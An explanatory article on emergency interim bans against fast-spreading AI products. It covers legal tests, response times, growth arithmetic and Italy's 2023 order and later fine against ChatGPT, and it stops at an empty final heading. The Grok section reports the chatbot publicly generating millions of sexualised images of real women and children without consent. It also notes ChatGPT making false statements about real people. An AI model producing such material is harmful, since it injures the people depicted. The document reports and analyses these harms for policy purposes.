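# Emergency interim bans on fast-spreading AI products

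## What an emergency interim ban is

An emergency interim ban is an order that stops or restricts a product before the authority issuing it has finished its investigation. The authority acts on an initial review of the evidence and continues investigating while the ban is in force before making a final decision. The term also covers a suspension that a company agrees to under pressure from a regulator, since the product becomes unavailable either way.

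Emergency interim bans are much older than AI. Aviation authorities ground aircraft, courts grant injunctions while a lawsuit is pending, and financial and consumer regulators hold similar powers. Competition authorities, which police monopolies and cartels, call their version "interim measures" and have written down the reasoning behind it in unusual detail. That reasoning appears in the OECD's *Interim Measures in Antitrust Investigations* (2022), a background note for a club of mostly wealthy countries, and in the International Competition Network's *ICN Checklist for an Effective Use of Interim Measures* (2026), from a forum of competition agencies. An early AI case is Italy's urgent order of March 2023 against ChatGPT, which Liguori and Foco (2023) summarise in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*.

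Two measures from 2026 look like interim bans but fall outside the definition. The first is a Chinese regulation on AI companions, which are chatbots that play friends, partners or dead relatives. It took effect on 15 July, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pulled their companion apps to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*). Users lost their companions almost overnight, but the regulators had followed the ordinary rule-making process. They closed a consultation on the draft on 25 January (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial intelligence authority governance in interim measures*) and published the final text on 10 April with three months' notice (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Although the official title contains the word "interim", the regulation is a general rule that did not come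 from an investigation of a particular product.

The US order against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek fails the definition for another reason. It binds the government only as a customer. The Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove them, citing possible data transfers to China and malware (Kanchwala, *US Orders Ban On Chinese AI Technology Deepseek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The order is dated 24 July but became public only in October (EconoTimes, *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products*, 2026). Private firms and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026), and agencies can ask for exceptions (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026).

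### The life of a ban

| Stage | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crash, a data breach, a wave of misuse, a complaint | The authority's staff, sometimes at a third party's request | An urgent case |
| Provisional finding | Whatever evidence is at hand | The authority | A provisional view that a breach or a danger is likely |
| Order | The provisional finding and the reasons for haste | The authority, or a court at its request | A binding text with grounds, scope and starting time |
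| Execution | The order | The provider, meaning the company that runs the product and can switch it off; sometimes network operators or app stores | A product that is off or restricted |
| Conditions | The company's answers and proposals | The authority, often after negotiation | A list of changes, usually with deadlines |
| Ending | Proof of the changes, a final decision, a court ruling or an expired time limit | The authority or a court | A product that returns unchanged, returns altered or stays off |

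*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts dangerous systems, follows the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX through all six stages. On 13 March 2019, days after the second of two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred the aircraft from American operations and airspace with immediate effect. It had only preliminary evidence, and nobody had established the cause. Planes already in the air could fly on to their soonest planned landing. In November 2020 the agency lifted the prohibition and issued a directive listing the corrections that every aircraft needed before its next flight. The return had depended on proof that the danger was gone, not on a set date or the close of the accident investigation.

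Who may sign the order varies by country and area of law. In the United States, a workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first go to court. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order under the Clean Air Act when a lawsuit is impracticable. Competition agencies in many countries impose interim measures directly, but those of Japan, Israel, Lithuania and the United States must ask a judge. In Italy, the president of the data protection authority signed the ChatGPT order alone, and the board ratified it nine days later (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023).

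A ban on software differs most from a ban on machines in how it is carried out. An authority can require a change to the software instead of its withdrawal. When the US road safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, the company sent out an update with new driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. The weakness of an order that binds one party is that others may still have the same capability. Users can also circumvent a ban by technical means or by switching to a close substitute. A provider that simply disobeys is easier to deal with. The International Competition Network explains that the authority need only prove a breach of the order and can leave the original suspicion for the main case. For example, France's competition authority fined Google for failing to comply with an interim order to negotiate in good faith with press publishers.

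Unlike aviation regulators, AI regulators have no settled routine for putting conditions on a return to service. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, from statutes to company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None fully specifies when a stopped system may run again, so an authority that bans an AI product largely has to write the terms of its return case by case.

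### The test an authority must pass

Most legal systems require a similar showing before an interim ban. An EU submission to the OECD describes the European test, which judges developed before legislators wrote it down. The infringement must be plausible at first sight, and the ban must be needed to prevent serious and irreparable damage. The ban must also be proportionate.

Lawyers call the plausible infringement *fumus boni iuris*, roughly the appearance of a good case. The authority has only part of the evidence at this point, so it does not have to prove a violation to the standard of a final decision, and it should label its findings as provisional. Countries differ on how likely the breach must be. Safety regulators often act on danger instead of a breach. For example, the order that grounded the 737 MAX did not depend on showing that any airline had broken a rule.

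The urgency requirement is called *periculum in mora*, or danger in delay. The harm must already be happening or be foreseeable in the near future. The OECD notes that if the main investigation is likely to take long, that is itself a reason to act now. But if the authority spends a long time preparing the interim order, the company can argue that the matter was never urgent.

Countries differ on what "cannot be undone" means. Some require irreparable harm, which on the strictest reading excludes anything that money could later compensate. Others accept irreversible harm, meaning that nobody can restore the earlier state. The difference matters for digital products. Perez describes an English case in which a woman whose phone had gone missing won an injunction against strangers spreading her intimate images. The order could restrain further copying but could do nothing about the copies already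 out. Under a strict irreparability standard, a company might answer that victims can sue for damages, but that answer fails under an irreversibility standard.

When deciding whether to grant an interim ban, American courts usually weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning the case, the threat of irreparable harm, the balance of hardships and the public interest. Government agencies have an easier time than private plaintiffs because, according to the US Department of Justice, courts have held that an agency enforcing a federal statute need not separately show irreparable harm.

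Proportionality limits the order to what is needed to prevent the immediate harm, so an interim measure is often narrower than the investigation. A US court applied similar reasoning after the Department of the Interior responded to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill by halting deepwater drilling for six months. The judge criticised a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulted the department for assuming every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. An authority that banned a whole class of AI products because one of them caused harm would invite the same objection.

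In practice, the requirements trade off against each other. The OECD observes that agencies and courts may accept a weaker case on the breach when the possible harm is very large or imminent, and that a strong case on the breach can make up for less urgency. The economists Caminade, Chapsal and Penglase, whose model the OECD describes, still want a minimum probability, because otherwise an authority could justify almost any ban by imagining a terrible enough harm.

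### Acting before the company has spoken

An authority normally hears a company before ruling against it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs the enforcement of product rules, gives companies at least ten working days to respond to a planned measure, and the product stays on sale during that time. The regulation therefore lets an authority skip the hearing when urgency makes it impossible, on grounds such as health or safety. Article 94 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, extends these procedural rights to providers of general-purpose AI models.

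The company gets its procedural protections after the order is issued. Under the EU regulation, the authority must state the exact grounds of the order, tell the company its remedies and the deadlines for using them, hear the company as soon as possible and review the order promptly. The few competition agencies with a similar power can confirm, amend or revoke the measure after reading the company's reply. The European Commission lacks this power. Before imposing even interim antitrust measures, it must send formal charges, open its file and hold an oral hearing on request, though with shorter deadlines.

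Time limits are a second safeguard, but they vary. A direct order under the US Clean Air Act lasts at most sixty days, while South Africa's Competition Tribunal can extend an interim order after six months for up to six more. Brazil's competition authority may set no end date. Because many countries also allow renewals, the OECD considers the temporary nature of these measures to have limited relevance in practice.

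In most countries an appeal does not suspend the ban, since that would defeat its purpose, but in many a judge may suspend it if there are serious doubts about its legality. How closely judges should review these bans is disputed. Critics of interim powers object that the same body often imposes the interim measure and later decides the case, which they see as hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. A British expert panel on digital competition argued in 2019 that the authority will use its interim powers less if companies can reopen the full merits on appeal. The UK government accepted this in 2022 and announced that it would narrow the grounds of appeal. Both concerns are reasonable, and the choice between them depends mainly on whether one worries more about wrongly banning a product or failing to ban a harmful one.

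### Five endings

An interim ban can end in five ways:

- The authority *lifts it on conditions* because the company has changed the product or promised to.
- The authority *withdraws* it because it no longer thinks the ban justified, with no change to the product.
- A court or higher body *annuls* it.
- The ban *lapses* when it reaches its legal time limit and nobody renews it.
- The authority or a legislature *makes it permanent* by putting a lasting rule with the same or similar effect in its place.

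The 737 MAX prohibition was lifted subject to conditions. An interim ban in Portugal came close to becoming permanent. In May 2020 the country's competition authority suspended a pact among football clubs not to hire players who had unilaterally ended their contracts, and in April 2022 it found that the pact broke competition law and imposed a fine of about €11.3 million.

A ban counts as *reversed* only if it is withdrawn or annulled, which means the authority or a court has rejected the ban itself. When a ban is lifted on conditions, the product has changed and the authority still stands by its concern. Newspapers tend to report "ban lifted" in both cases because the product comes back, but treating them as the same makes interim bans seem to be reversed far more often than they are.

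An authority's decision to lift a ban on conditions is only weak evidence that the ban was right. A company losing a national market may agree to changes it would have fought in a longer case. The OECD notes that interim measures are meant mainly to prevent serious and irreparable harm but can also give an authority leverage in negotiations. These deals generally leave open whether the company broke the law.

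An agency can also issue a new ban after a court annuls the first. When a court blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium as badly reasoned, the Department of the Interior withdrew it and issued a second one to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court overturned that finding because the injunction covered only the first moratorium.

### The two errors

An authority that decides early can ban a harmless product (a false positive) or leave a harmful one running (a false negative). A rule that makes one error rarer tends to make the other more common. In Caminade and colleagues' model, a ban is worth considering when the expected irreparable harm from wrongly doing nothing exceeds that from wrongly imposing one.

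A mistaken ban can do lasting damage. After the drilling moratorium, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drillers later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate that the coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs as a result. According to the OECD note, in digital markets where one firm tends to take the whole market, a wrong order against one competitor may determine which firm wins.

An authority usually faces worse consequences for banning a product wrongly than for wrongly failing to ban one. After a wrongful ban, the company can sue, a court may quash the order, and the authority may owe costs or damages. If the authority wrongly holds back, the harm falls on scattered people who may never learn that it could have acted. Some commentators conclude that regulators will tend not to act, although a series of bans that survive in court also builds an authority's reputation.

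Hard numbers are scarce. Brazil's competition authority, one of the more active users of interim measures, granted 15 of the 37 requests it analysed between May 2012 and June 2022, according to a column from Competition Policy International (2023). That shows some selectivity, but nobody can say how many of the 22 refusals were errors without knowing what happened afterwards. For AI, Perez had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of harm, kept 1,213 of them, and found no stop in roughly eighty per cent. Because the collection contains only harmful incidents, it can reveal missed stops but not unnecessary ones. The eighty per cent also includes cases that nobody could have stopped. Where a stop was possible and did not happen, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for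 AI agents, which act on their own in software or in the world.

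## How fast AI products spread and how fast regulators act

Much of the value of an interim ban depends on how quickly people adopt the product and how long the authority takes to step in. An authority that needs a month to issue an order can do little about a harm that is over in ten days, but it can do a great deal about one that is still growing a year later.

### The first weeks of a launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Five days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had passed a million registered users. The bank UBS estimated from web-traffic data that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The two figures are not directly comparable because UBS counted people who used the site during the month.

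ChatGPT's phone app launched in May 2023, half a year after the website, and newspapers usually mean the app when they say that a rival has "beaten ChatGPT's launch". The app's launch is easier to beat because many people could already use the website and had no need of an app. The app had about 606,000 iPhone downloads in its first week, when it was available only in the United States. According to the app-data firm Sensor Tower, it reached a billion monthly users three years after its release, faster than any other mobile app.

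The Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot app on 10 January 2025, according to SBS's *What is DeepSeek?*. Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) estimates that the app had just over a million downloads from Apple's and Google's stores after two weeks. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India* (2025) reports that it reached first place in Apple's store on 26 January and had 16 million downloads in its first 18 days, against 9 million for ChatGPT's app at the same age. Downloads are a weaker measure than accounts, because they show that people installed the app but not whether they used it more than once.

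New features can spread faster than new apps because they reach existing users, who don't need to install another app. OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, and on 3 April its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images with it. Most of those images stayed in private chats unless the user posted them.

Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing AI videos, launched by invitation only in the United States and Canada at the end of September 2025. Bill Peebles, who ran it, said it passed a million downloads in under five days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's TikTok of AI slop hit one million downloads faster than ChatGPT*. Appfigures estimated only 627,000 iPhone downloads in the first seven days, compared with 606,000 for ChatGPT, according to Storyboard18's *Sora’s first-week downloads rival ChatGPT’s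 iOS launch, despite invite-only rollout* (2025). Appfigures has to estimate downloads that OpenAI can see directly, so a regulator relying on outside data might think a product is much smaller than it is.

Meta's Muse, an assistant that carries out tasks for its users, is the largest app launch of 2026 so far, but it started slowly. Three days after its release on 8 September, it had about 83,000 iPhone downloads in the United States (Sunil, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*). After 40 days it had 10.2 million US downloads on all phones, a mark only 11 other apps had reached as quickly, according to Sensor Tower data reported in Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026). ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million US downloads after 40 days but about 15 million worldwide (IT之家, 2026, *Meta AI助手Muse上线40天美国下载量破千万，仅11款应用曾达成该纪录*). Muse was available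 only in the United States and Canada.

Meta drove much of this growth through advertising. It promoted Muse in apps that 3.6 billion people use every day and spent an estimated 39 per cent of its October advertising budget on the product. A company of that size can partly control how fast a product spreads, so a regulator cannot infer from a slow first week that the product will stay small.

### Response times

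The table gives the response time of five interim bans, counted once from the product's launch and once from the trigger.

| Product and authority | Launch | Interim ban | Days from launch | Days from trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 30 November 2022 | 30 March 2023 | 120 | 10, from a data breach |
| DeepSeek's app, Italy | 10 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 20 | 2, from the authority's questions to the company |
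| DeepSeek's app, South Korea | 10 January 2025 | 15 February 2025 | 36 | 15, from the authority's questions to the company |
| Grok's image editing, Indonesia | 29 December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 12 | 10, from the start of the surge in misuse |
| Claude Fable 5, United States | June 2026 | June 2026 | 3 | – |

These measures took different forms. The two Italian orders restricted the companies' use of Italians' personal data. In South Korea, DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads, but people who already had the app could keep using it. Indonesia had network operators block Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. The order against Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, relied on export-control law.

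The time from launch to regulatory response fell from 120 days in 2023 to 20 and 36 days in 2025, and to 12 and 3 days in 2026. The time from trigger to response (last column) shows no clear trend. It was 10 days in 2023, 2 and 15 days in 2025, and 10 days in January 2026. The time between launch and trigger got shorter. ChatGPT had been running for 110 days before the data breach, DeepSeek's app for about 20 before the authorities wrote to the company, and Grok's image editing for two before the surge. In this small set of cases, products now attract trouble or attention sooner, and the authorities react about as quickly as they did before.

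The choice of trigger matters a good deal, though. For DeepSeek in Italy, counting from the day the app topped Apple's store gives four days instead of two. For ChatGPT, one could argue that the authority's main complaints, about the data OpenAI had used for training, applied from the first day and that the breach only drew attention to them. An authority defending the urgency of its action in court will prefer the later starting point.

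The table also includes only cases in which somebody acted. Most of the AI incidents in Perez's study have no response time because nobody stopped the system. The five bans can show how fast an authority can act, but not how fast authorities usually act.

Even a formal interim power can be slow. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp while it investigated whether Meta had shut them out illegally (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission had begun looking at Meta's terms in 2025 and threatened an order in April, so more than five months passed before it acted. It then gave Meta five days to comply (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). The order runs until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, which has no deadline. It forces a company to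 admit AI products rather than banning them, but the Commission gave the usual reason for acting quickly. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said that rivals might have to leave the market before the case ended.

### Ordinary proceedings

Against these response times, the ordinary route takes one to four years. The cases below all ended in fines.

| Proceeding | Opened | Decision announced | Length |
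|---|---|---|---|
| Italian data protection authority against OpenAI, over ChatGPT | March 2023 | December 2024 | 21 months |
| Irish data protection authority against Meta, over data transfers to the United States | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 months |
| Irish data protection authority against TikTok, over data transfers to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | 44 months |
| European Commission against X, under the Digital Services Act | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 months |
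| European Commission against Apple and Meta, under the Digital Markets Act | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 months |

The first row gives the clearest comparison because the same authority dealt with the same product throughout. It restricted ChatGPT ten days after the breach and took another 21 months to impose a fine. Ireland handles many of the largest data protection cases because many technology companies have their European headquarters there. The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on how platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, and the fine on X was the first under it. The Digital Markets Act sets fair-dealing rules for the largest platforms. The Commission aims to finish cases under it in about a year, and the two against Apple and Meta came close to that target.

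Some of the delay comes before any case opens. The strictest rules of the Digital Services Act apply only to services the Commission has put on a list. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot on the list (CNA, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). That was 1,370 days after ChatGPT launched.

Ordinary proceedings can be slow even when they are well run, because a final decision has to survive an appeal and the company has a right to see the evidence and answer it. But a procedure that takes two years will almost always finish after the product has stopped growing or people have moved on to something else.

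### When use keeps doubling

The cost of delay depends on how use grows. Suppose that the total use of a product, in downloads or conversations or images, doubles every *d* days. If the total is *U* today, then after a further delay of *D* days it is

*U* × 2^(*D*/*d*).

Each doubling time of delay doubles the total use of the product before the order, so a delay of three doubling times means eight times as much use. Half of all use before the order happens in the last doubling time.

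In an extreme case, DeepSeek's app went from about one million downloads on 24 January 2025 to 16 million on about 28 January, doubling four times in four days. The two numbers come from different firms, and Appfigures gave the first as "more than a million", so the true pace was probably somewhat slower. Still, at a doubling a day, downloads would have quadrupled in the two days between the Italian authority's questions and its order. That pace could not have lasted long, because nine more doublings would have exceeded the world's population.

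Muse spread more slowly. Its downloads rose from 83,000 after three days to 10.2 million after forty, doubling about every five days. The first figure leaves out Android phones, which makes the growth look a little faster than it was. By mid-October, daily use was growing much more slowly than that. Muse had 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, 15 per cent more than a week before, and at that rate the number doubles in about five weeks.

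Indonesia needed 12 days in the Grok case. Over 12 days at DeepSeek's pace in late January, the total would multiply by about 4,000, so the growth would have to stop before then. At Muse's average pace over its first forty days, the total would grow almost fivefold. At Muse's pace in October, the number of daily users would grow by 27 per cent. The same delay may therefore be disastrous or minor depending on the week in which it falls, and regulators usually learn which only afterwards.

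Steady doubling also means that a late order can still prevent more use than it missed. As long as the doubling lasts, the next doubling time will bring as much use as the product's whole history up to now. Italy's order against ChatGPT came 120 days after launch, when UBS's count had already passed 100 million people, but almost all of ChatGPT's use still lay ahead.

### When use peaks and fades

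Other products spread in a short burst. Sora's monthly downloads were 0.5 million in September 2025, 2.5 million in October, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January, a total of 9.6 million, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. An order at the end of October would have come before 69 per cent of those downloads, one at the end of November before 35 per cent, and one at the end of December before 12 per cent. OpenAI discontinued the app in March 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported.

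When a product spreads in a burst, the amount of use that an order can still prevent shrinks every day, until little is left except a tail. Under steady doubling, a late order misses more past use, but it can also prevent more future use.

An AI app's downloads can fall sharply while its existing users keep using it. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude app in August 2026 were 57 per cent below their March high, according to Apptopia, another app-data firm, but its daily users were only 12.4 per cent below their June peak. Downloads measure new users, so daily use is the better measure when the concern is how a chatbot handles personal data or treats a lonely teenager. An order issued after downloads peak may still address most of that harm. When the concern is the making of abusive pictures, the better measure is the number of pictures made.

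### The Grok burst

The Grok case shows the burst pattern most clearly because outside researchers counted the harmful items directly. In late December 2025, Grok gained a feature that let X users alter photographs by replying to a post with a request. People soon asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The spread was fast in large part because the tool was on X, where the photographs and the audience already were. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that someone making a fake intimate picture previously had to find a suitable tool, obtain photographs of the victim, generate the image in private and then publish it elsewhere. On X, a user could do all of this with a single reply.

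Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, or about 35,000 a day. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, through 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 490,000 a day and fourteen times the earlier rate, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). The Guardian reported that requests peaked on 2 January. Reuters counted 102 requests to undress people in ten minutes that day, DW reported.

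The most widely cited estimate of the harm comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online abuse. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the nonprofit counted 12,995 of these, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that gives about 3.0 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

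The estimate of three million sexualized images generated by Grok covers the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 9 January as the last day, but 11 days from 29 December end on the 8th.) Indonesia issued the first national block on 10 January, so no national block could have reduced that total.

If we assume, for simplicity, that Grok posted its 490,000 images a day at an even rate from 31 December and that 65 per cent of them were sexualised, each day of delay allowed about 320,000 more sexualised images. An order that stopped the feature everywhere from the start of 3 January, three days into the surge, would have prevented about 1.9 million. The same order from 7 January would have prevented about 600,000. Requests peaked on 2 January, so the estimate for the later order is probably too high. Both estimates also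 assume an authority that could switch the feature off worldwide, which Indonesia could not do because a national block affects only that country's users.

The provider acted first. X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, according to the Times, or on 9 January, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X added restrictions on images that undress real people. Several governments had already opened investigations by then, so the company was under pressure.

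The count of three million comes from a sample of 20,000, so chance alone could shift it by only about 30,000 images either way. The range for images of children is proportionally wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because the sample held just 101 of them. The larger doubts concern what the Center counted. It used an AI tool to sort the images and included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. That would include a woman's own beach photograph that she had asked Grok to brighten. The Center did not look at the users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell whether the person pictured had agreed, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether Grok had invented the person.

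Other counts are lower but of a similar order. The Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 41 per cent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center's own figure for women was almost two million. AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day in early January, about three fifths of the Center's average rate.

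None of these studies measured consent, which is the most important gap for a regulator. But even if only one in ten of the estimated 3 million images had been non-consensual, that would have been 300,000 in 11 days, which would still support the point about timing. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

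A ban imposed after a burst of output also leaves the earlier material online. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget, and some images that X had removed from posts could still be opened at their direct web addresses. An authority that acts late may achieve more by ordering deletion than by blocking the tool.

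After the initial burst, there was still abuse for a ban to stop. Fontana and colleagues sampled about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, weeks after X had tightened its rules. Grok had produced an image in about 50,000 of the conversations they could analyse. Using an AI model and human checks, they found that about 1,500 of these, or 3 per cent, contained intimate images of real people made without consent, and that such images appeared throughout the period. Private individuals made up 23 per cent of the targets. The 3 per cent is not comparable with the Center's 65 per cent, because the researchers used a much narrower definition, counting only cases in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. The total number of such images also cannot be worked out from the sample, because the researchers capped their collection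 at about 60,000 conversations a day.

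## Data protection orders against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and others

Data protection authorities were the first regulators to take AI chatbots offline, using powers that predate those products. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to almost any company that handles information about identifiable people in Europe. A chatbot company handles such information when it trains its model on text from the web and when people type in questions. An authority can therefore act without an AI law and without deciding whether AI is dangerous.

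### Who can stop the processing

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets a national authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Processing means almost anything done with personal data, from collecting it to deleting it. A chatbot cannot answer people in Italy without processing their questions and account details, so an order to stop processing their data in effect closes the service there. A company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

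The location of a company's European base determines which authority may use the power. Under the one-stop-shop rule in Article 56, the authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead on processing that affects several countries. The other authorities can object to its draft decisions, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles disputes. An establishment requires real activity through stable arrangements, not just an entry in a company register, as PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, explains. A company without an EU establishment has no lead authority, so every national authority can act against it on its own territory.

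Once there is a lead authority, the others can still act under Article 66 if they see an urgent need to protect people's rights. They can adopt provisional measures at once, but these apply only on their own territory and for at most three months. An authority that wants lasting measures can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must take within two weeks.

The three-month limit therefore protects companies with an EU establishment. OpenAI had none in March 2023 and DeepSeek had none in January 2025, so Italy's orders against them were based on Article 58 alone and had no expiry date. Italian rules provided a different safeguard for the ChatGPT order. The president of the data protection authority, the Garante, had signed it alone, so it would have lapsed unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month, as the newspaper Il Foglio (2023) reported.

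### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in an open-source software library made ChatGPT show some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. OpenAI took the service down and fixed the bug the same day. The breach potentially affected 440 people in Italy, where ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the final decision in the case by the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali.

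The Garante learned of the breach from the press. OpenAI had reported it to the Irish authority on 23 March, because it was about to set up a subsidiary in Ireland, and assumed that the Irish authority would tell the others. A week later the Garante issued its order, which covered much more than the breach. Liguori and Foco list four findings: OpenAI gave people no notice of how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about real people, and did not check ages although its own terms excluded children under 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. OpenAI then blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate.

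Lawyers questioned the haste almost at once. On the mailing list of Nexa (2023), an internet research centre in Turin, Carlo Blengino objected that the president had acted alone on grounds of exceptional urgency without explaining why the matter was urgent. His objection was fair, because OpenAI had fixed the bug ten days earlier and the Garante's other findings concerned practices that went back at least to the launch four months before. The daily growth in the number of people affected would have been a reasonable ground for urgency, but the Garante should have stated it in the order.

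Negotiations took less than two weeks. OpenAI wrote to the authority on 3 April, its executives met the board by video on 5 April, and on 6 and 7 April the company sent the authority letters offering changes and asking it to lift the order. Rather than lift it, the board set nine conditions on 11 April. Under the decision published by Garante Privacy, the board would suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven.

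| Condition | Deadline (2023) | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how their data trains the models | 30 April | Published a privacy policy covering training |
| Let people, including non-users, object to this use | 30 April | Put up an online form for people in Europe |
| Let people correct false statements about them or, failing that, have their data erased | 30 April | Offered an email address and the same form, and said it was still researching correction |
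| Show the privacy notice before sign-up | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
| Stop relying on the user's contract as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" |
| Let users keep their own chats out of training | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| Ask for users' ages and exclude minors | 30 April | Refused under-13s and let older teenagers in if they confirmed a parent's consent |
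| Verify ages properly | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Hired an outside age-checking firm |
| Run a public information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran a newspaper campaign that the Garante had not agreed |

Legitimate interest is a legal basis that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The Garante had let OpenAI choose between this basis and consent, so the company did not have to ask people's permission before training on their data.

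OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day, 29 days after the order. The authority had set its terms on 11 April, which some accounts give as the date of the return. OpenAI had asked the Garante to revoke the order, but the Garante suspended it on conditions and kept the right to intervene again if the changes proved inadequate.

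OpenAI had more trouble meeting the two later conditions. For age checks, it first sent the Garante a list of options, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit cards, and the Garante replied that the choice was up to the company. In September OpenAI picked the British firm Yoti, which would estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, or check an identity document. Yoti would pass on only a session number and the result. The risk assessment OpenAI filed for this system covered only users in Italy.

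OpenAI and the Garante quarrelled openly over the campaign. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI placed notices in the newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and *La Repubblica* carried an interview with OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati. The Garante had also asked for radio and television notices and a say over the content, and it objected strongly three days after the newspaper notices appeared. OpenAI then offered to place broadcast messages, but the Garante judged them unlikely to reach enough people.

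### The fine

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned to service. On 26 January 2024 the Garante charged OpenAI with several breaches of the GDPR, and on 2 November it fined the company €15 million, or 1.58 per cent of its 2023 turnover. It announced the decision on 20 December.

The breach that had triggered the interim ban accounted for only €320,000 of that sum, about 2 per cent. The Garante rated it a minor infringement because it affected few people and OpenAI had fixed it quickly. It fined OpenAI a total of €9 million for the missing notices, legal basis and age checks. The remaining €5.68 million, well over a third of the fine, was for the information campaign, on which OpenAI had not kept to the terms that allowed it back into the Italian market. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

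By then OpenAI had a lead authority, the Irish Data Protection Commission, which had formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's European establishment on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the charges. The Garante therefore kept the infringements it considered finished, such as the failure to report the breach, and sent Ireland those it considered ongoing, above all ChatGPT's false statements about people. It also referred to Ireland the question of whether legitimate interest can justify training on people's data at all (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*).

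### What the Court of Rome annulled

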